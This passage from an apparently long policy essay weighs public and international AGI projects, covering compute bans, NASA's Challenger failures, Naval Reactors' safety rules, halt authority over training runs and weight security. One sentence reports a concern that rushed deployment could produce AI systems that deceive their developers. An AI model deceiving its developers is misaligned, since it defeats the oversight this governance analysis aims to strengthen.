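Bostrom's main reason is that the plan suits those who already have the power to block it. Founders and investors would keep their property, and governments would not have to raise the money. The plan also uses company law that courts have long tested, so it could start immediately, while an international project might need years of negotiation. Bostrom doubts that an international project could keep secrets if it recruited staff from nearly 200 countries. He also does not accept that nationalisation would be more democratic, since an American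 takeover would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere.

Foreign shareholders would also have some legal protection. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution's requirement that the government pay for property it takes also covers foreigners who own property in the US. A foreign government that would profit from an American company's success might feel less need to race against it or sabotage it.

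Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a step towards this model, but a modest investment would buy little influence. €1 billion, roughly EFAI's opening budget, would buy about 0.13% of the company at its May 2026 value. The same money gives seven European governments a laboratory whose research they can direct. Most people in the world also have no savings to invest. Bostrom replies that taxes on the profits would pay for public services in many countries, and that nationalisation by one state would leave more people out.

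Critics also object that the model would greatly enrich founders and early investors who helped create the danger. Governments could respond by raising taxes on very large gains, which Bostrom considers compatible with the model as long as the taxes do not amount to confiscation.

A more serious problem for safety is that the companies would still have rivals. Wider ownership might help a little. An investor who owns equal parts of every AI company loses nothing when a customer moves from one to another, so large funds that hold shares in all of them have less reason to want a race. But these funds would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down, and they do not decide when a company releases a model. China might also keep its own projects, because the US could restrict exports of AI whoever owned the shares. Bostrom accepts that shareholdings alone are not enough to make America's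 rivals give up.

A government could remove the rivalry by allowing only one company to build AGI, which Bostrom's model permits. As with MAGIC, other countries would also have to stop trying to build it. Bostrom argues that if governments ever became willing to close their own projects in favour of an international one, they might do the same for a company in which they could all invest. As he recognises, China might well see the two differently, since the company would be American.

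### The ban that exclusivity depends on

A ban on competitors would make a public project much cheaper. The near-frontier project described earlier would have to raise its spending every year to keep up with the companies. If nobody else could train frontier models, the project could keep its original budget and improve its models at its own pace. Recruitment would also be easier, because researchers who wanted to work on new frontier models would have only one employer to choose. Companies would still compete for good engineers to build smaller systems, but they would probably offer lower salaries.

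These savings come from the ban, so a project would not get them just by being called exclusive. If a few large developers continued in a country that had not joined, the project would have to match their spending and might lose staff to them. The budget for an exclusive project should therefore include the cost of persuading or forcing the rest of the world to stop.

Governments would have to do several things at once. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system in which states prohibit training above a compute limit, track new chips, allow those chips to go only to monitored data centres, and restrict research that lets developers do more with less compute. Each state would need good evidence that its rivals were obeying the same rules. States would also need a response to violations, which in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*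 (2025) starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions.

The number of organisations the ban affects depends on the limit. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 chip can do about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. The last column is based on the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which Berg and Ho thought the US might have by the end of 2027.

| Limit | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days | Cost of those chips | Clusters of that size in 27 million chips |
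|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MAGIC) | 290 | $13 million | About 93,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (Intelsat for AGI) | 290,000 | $13 billion | About 93 |

A training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would mainly affect the largest companies and a few governments. A limit of 10²⁴ would also affect universities and medium-sized firms in many countries, so it would be much harder to enforce. But the higher limit would allow anyone to train a model like Grok 3. The largest commercial runs had probably passed 10²⁷ FLOP before Forethought published its plan. Its draft treaty restricts training but does not require companies to stop using the models they already have.

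Either limit would also have to fall over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given model every year, then after five years nine chips, costing about $400,000, could do what 290 can do now. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC would have to keep lowering its cap. Restricting research would slow these improvements, but governments would have to tell scientists which ideas they may not work on, in a field where many experiments need only a few chips.

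Even an imperfect ban would be useful. The earlier formula for a public project's lag also gives an exclusive project's lead over outside developers. If outsiders have a tenth of the project's budget and training costs fall 3.2-fold a year, they are two years behind. If restrictions on research slow that fall to twofold a year, they are 3.3 years behind. The project could pause for about as long as its lead before an outsider caught up, provided nobody stole its weights or methods.

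MAGIC would begin with the ban and the laboratory together, while the draft agreement on superintelligence would begin with the ban alone. A globally monitored project would be one possible condition for lifting that ban, along with years of demonstrated success in alignment research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states. A successful project would also concentrate power dangerously, because those in charge of it might become stronger than any of the governments that created it.

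Starting the project early may make countries more willing to give up their own frontier AI, because they would get something in return. But a coalition that could enforce the ban would already have the time that an exclusive project is supposed to provide. It could spend $400 million a year on a safety laboratory while it decided whether to build more capable AI.

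## Checking whether public control makes AI safer

A coalition that banned its competitors would give its project time, but the project might not use that time to make AI safer. The same doubt applies to a small laboratory with no power over anyone. The claim that AI becomes safer when its developer needs no revenue rests on four premises:

1. Commercial pressure leads developers to make unsafe choices.
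2. A public project does not face that pressure.
3. No equally strong pressure replaces it.
4. The project spends its freedom on safety.

The earlier example of a safety measure shows how much depends on the last two. A public project loses no sales by being careful, so *s* is zero. But its government may fear losing ground to a rival state, a loss worth *r*, and may count only a share *w* of the benefit *e* that goes to everyone else. The project will then adopt the measure only if

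*b* + *w* × *e* > *c* + *r*.

With the same invented values (*b* = $70 million, *c* = $100 million, *e* = $500 million), a government that counted everybody would adopt the measure unless *r* exceeded $470 million. Suppose the benefit is spread evenly across the world's population, and an American project counts only Americans, who are 4.2% of that population. Their share is worth $21 million, so the project would reject the measure even if it had no rivals. Each additional member state raises *w*, which is a reason to prefer a multinational project to a national one.

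### Commercial pressure and its absence

Security gives some of the clearest evidence that competition makes companies less careful. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that an American developer that paid for enough protection against Chinese state hackers would risk falling behind its American rivals. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. A former OpenAI researcher told them that two flaws, which together would have let someone reach and copy the weights of the company's most valuable model, went unfixed for months after staff had reported them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer overtook it.

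Most of this evidence is testimony or inference about motives, and many of the witnesses are anonymous. Rocket launches provide some numbers. The Aerospace Corporation, which the US government funds, checks Air Force rockets before launch and has no cost or schedule targets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups may have flown different rockets and satellites, so the check probably explains only part of the gap. Because private companies also built the Air Force's rockets, the comparison supports independent checking more than public ownership.

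Whether a public project escapes commercial pressure depends on who pays for it. Harris and Harris doubt that the US government could fund a superintelligence project alone, because the big technology companies' yearly spending on infrastructure already equalled almost 20% of the federal budget that Congress sets each year. They would let private investors share the profits from any models the project could safely sell, while the government paid directly for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. Those investors would have the same reason as a company's shareholders to want an early release. Corporate sponsors and sales of model access would create similar but milder pressure.

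### Rivalry, prestige and budgets

Military rivalry can be at least as strong as competition for customers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the incautious development of the atomic bomb largely on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The project went ahead with its first test two months after Germany surrendered, despite slight concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

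Harris and Harris support a national project but expect the same problem. They warn that competition with China would push it to deploy AI systems before anyone knew how to stop those systems from deceiving their developers. They want the project to keep the option of not building superintelligence, but they also make a substantial lead over China its top priority. A director given both instructions would probably follow the one Congress asked about more often.

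Hastings-Woodhouse partly defends public control, arguing that if the government ran the only American project, it could set one rule for when to stop without worrying that a less careful American company would ignore it. This would end the race between American companies but not the race with China.

Agencies win money by promising impressive results by a certain date, so prestige, deadlines and the need to justify a budget tend to come together. These pressures can use up whatever freedom the project has. A government that funds a laboratory to become more competitive, as EFAI's founders mainly do, gives its managers no particular reason to spend spare time or money on safety.

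### The Challenger launch

Although NASA is a public agency, it took on commercial deadlines with the Space Shuttle. It had promised that the Shuttle would make spaceflight "routine and economical", which required frequent flights. In 1985 it flew nine missions, which strained its staff, yet it planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. It was also launching satellites for paying customers. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how commitments to those customers became pressure to fly a set number of missions on time.

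NASA's pursuit of prestige made the shortages worse. In 1984 astronauts retrieved two stranded satellites, a mission NASA had proposed to the insurers and prepared in ten months. The following year NASA cut $83 million from its $285 million budget for spare parts. Technicians preparing the Shuttle Challenger took 45 of about 300 required parts from other Shuttles.

The fatal weakness was in the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Since 1982 NASA had classed them as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. Inspectors found that hot gas had damaged or passed the seals on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next 16. In July 1985 the manager responsible for the boosters formally barred further launches until the problem was addressed, then waived the ban for six flights in a row.

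On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, learned that it would be about −3°C when Challenger launched the next morning. The company advised NASA in writing not to launch below 12°C (53°F). During a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice, although their engineers still objected. Nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the call, and the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the dispute. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

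The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the Challenger launch. The agency was trying to meet its own schedule, and its safety staff were too weak to resist. The Commission reported that the chief engineer, who was in charge of safety across NASA, had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. At the centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

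NASA set up a new safety office after the Challenger accident, but safety work still depended on money from the programmes it was supposed to check. In 2003 a second Shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the institutional causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed".

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint programme of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. By 2003 it had completed more than 5,500 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia board. The Department of Energy (2025) put the total at over 7,600 by the end of 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) credits the programme with more than 179 million miles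 of safe travel since 1948.

The programme achieved this during an arms race. The Soviet navy was also state-owned and in the same race, yet it had several serious reactor accidents, including a 1985 refuelling explosion that killed ten people. Public ownership and the absence of profit therefore do not explain the American record.

The Columbia board compared NASA with Naval Reactors and thought the most important difference was who controlled the safety rules. At Naval Reactors, technical staff set the requirements and approve any exceptions. Managers responsible for budgets and deadlines cannot waive the requirements, whereas NASA's Shuttle managers controlled both the engineering and the safety checks. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, longer than most political pressures last. If nobody objects to a proposal, managers must look for its weaknesses themselves.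 Since 1996 the programme has also trained more than 5,000 of its own people in the lessons of Challenger.

Naval Reactors also has steadier funding and a narrower job. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $2.346 billion for the programme for 2026, nearly all of which would remain available until spent rather than expiring at the end of the year. *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a US government assessment, gave the programme the highest possible rating and described its purpose as clear and unique.

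The Navy would also bear much of the harm from an accident. Its sailors live beside the reactors, and foreign governments admit its nuclear ships to more than 150 ports because they trust the ships. If an AI laboratory's model helped a stranger make a weapon, the laboratory's staff would be in no more danger than anyone else.

The comparison calls for caution for other reasons too. The programme supplies much of the evidence for its own record, and its work is secret. Reactor designs change slowly, and physicists understand the main dangers. The Navy also lost the nuclear submarine Thresher in 1963 with 129 people on board. Flooding probably started the accident, but an automatic reactor shutdown may have left the crew without the power to surface.

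An AI project could not prove itself in the same way, because it would train too few models. If each trial carries a risk *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an accident is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A clean record is still reasonably consistent with any accident risk that leaves at least a 5% chance of no accidents. After 7,600 reactor-years without an accident, the highest such risk is about 0.04% per reactor-year, or one accident in 2,500 reactor-years. After 20 frontier models without an accident, it is 14% per model. Governments would therefore have to judge an AI project by its rules until its record was much longer.

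### Who could stop the work

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes such rules for a US government project to build AGI, without arguing that there should be one. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever they scaled up a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability listed as dangerous. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time an alert took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have a representative argue their case before a panel, so their managers would not learn who had complained.

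Three parties could halt training:

| Who | How | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of the technical staff | Tells a duty officer, who stops the run; longer pauses need more senior approval | They may see danger first; Toyota lets any production worker stop the line |
| The President | Sends an order to the same officer, because the data centre has no outside connection | Leaders may be the first to learn of a diplomatic crisis |
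| A board of civilian technical experts | Decides whether to extend a pause or resume, and must approve each new stage | Congress would make its decisions binding, like those of the US nuclear regulator |

The board would vote before training began, after its first phase, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model gained new permissions. Each step would need a supermajority, so a minority could block it. The technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk was acceptably low. The American nuclear regulator similarly expects engineers to show that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more capable than today's, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the project would therefore probably have to pause.

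Other rules address the pressures that would replace the profit motive. One group would estimate the risk and another would manage it. A separate office would track China's progress, so that the builders could not exaggerate it to justify moving faster.

NASA's history suggests that a right to stop work is not enough. Its officials told the Columbia board that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the board found that this was not true in practice. People seldom use such a right if their careers depend on the schedule. The expert board would be harder to ignore because Congress would give it legal powers, but one of the models for it is a nuclear safety board whose members the president nominates. A president in a hurry could choose members who were also impatient. Long fixed terms, like that of the Naval Reactors director, would reduce this risk.

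Giving everyone the power to stop a training run also makes sabotage easier. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff only request a pause, but thinks letting them stop the run immediately is more cautious if danger could develop within hours. Short, needless stops would be affordable. Even if all work stopped, an hour's pause would cost the near-frontier project described earlier about $1.4 million.

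### One site or many

Harris and Harris claim that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI company in the US. Some of their evidence is public, including a former Google engineer's theft of AI trade secrets and a Chinese hacking group's attempts to trick OpenAI employees. Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials and company insiders, and parts of their report are blacked out. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Their claim is plausible, but the published evidence does not show that it is true of every company.

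They would build a new data centre far from any city and give only vetted people access. Teams that had studied upgrading existing centres to the necessary standard told them it probably could not be done. But a site this large would use too much power to hide, and they expect foreign states to try to sabotage it. They describe a $20,000 attack that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months. If the site were disabled, the project would have to stop or move to less secure buildings, where its models would be easier to steal.

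Replacing several AI companies with a single site can reduce the risk of theft. Suppose that five companies have equally good models and each has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. A thief needs only one model, so by the earlier formula for leaks the chance of a theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A single site would attract more determined thieves, but it would still be an improvement if its own risk stayed below 41%. It would make sabotage more damaging, however, because no other site could continue the work if it were destroyed. A complementary project would add a sixth target instead of replacing the five, and if it was as vulnerable as the others, the chance of a theft would rise to about 47%.

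Each additional member state adds officials and researchers who know the project's secrets, even if no member receives a copy of the weights. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one expert could explain to another, in ten minutes, an idea that makes training ten times more efficient. Good oversight also exposes secrets to more people, because a board can't judge a safety case without seeing sensitive information, and Harris and Harris want as few people as possible to have it. A reasonable compromise would be to let each member send inspectors who can examine everything on the site but take nothing away.

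Harris and Harris also believe defences alone would fail, so they would combine the project with operations to disrupt Chinese AI projects. Such operations would be hard to reconcile with a safety mission, because a rival under attack has more reason to hurry and hide its work.

### Does the idea distract from binding limits?

The 2026 essay that calls a CERN for AI a distraction assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement rather than research. It argues that the realistic version of the project, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with companies, would do little for safety. Merging the leading companies during a pause would do much more, according to the essay, but it considers their agreement unlikely. It therefore recommends that governments negotiate binding "red lines" for AI now, then create an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that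 states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

This plan has some momentum. AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for some kind of international oversight. The essay also argues that rules usually come before the institutions that work out the details. This was true of the EU's AI Act but less so of nuclear weapons, since the IAEA opened in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

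The best reply is that enforcement needs research too. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but as Hastings-Woodhouse explains, computation leaves no such physical trace. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre but not tell what they had been computing. Some researchers want to build the rules into the chips themselves. Estimates of how long this would take range from about 18 months of concentrated work for a prototype to several years for a system in use.

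The US and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem after signing a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests. They disagreed for years about how to check compliance. In 1988 their scientists tried out measurement methods together at each other's test sites, and the treaty came into force in 1990. The agreement needed both this experiment and better relations between the two governments, which were at least as important.

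People who disagree about much else support this kind of work. Harris and Harris reject any agreement that relies on trusting China, but they want the American project to develop chips that would make trust unnecessary. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. It recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together.

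This reply works for a public laboratory that studies verification, which Hastings-Woodhouse would keep outside the secret part of the project so that other countries could take part. It is much weaker for a public frontier model. The essay is also right that ministers have limited time, and a dispute over which country hosts a giant data centre could take up most of it. Governments could start with limits that inspectors can already check, such as the number of chips at a site, while researchers work on the rest.

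### A checklist for a proposed project

Few proposals include a rule for ending the project. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was not close to having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason, but the work continued. An AI project should decide at the outset what would end it, such as a safety problem it can't solve or the end of the threat it was meant to counter. It should also have a closing date that members must vote to extend, and money set aside to guard or destroy its models afterwards.

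| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate:** what is the project for? | Safety comes first in the founding document, with a protected share of money and computing time | Safety is one aim among several, or the stated purpose is to win a race |
| **Authority to halt:** who can stop the work? | Each new stage needs approval from people with no responsibility for the schedule | Staff may raise concerns, but the managers they report to decide |
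| **Independent testing:** who checks the results? | Testers have their own budget, full access and the right to publish | The programme under test pays the testers or can keep their findings secret |
| **Stable money:** can it afford to wait? | Funding lasts several years and does not depend on releasing a model | It needs sales, sponsors or an impressive demonstration to survive the next budget |
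| **Ending:** what would close it? | Written conditions, a closing date and a plan for the model weights | Only a loss of political support can end it |
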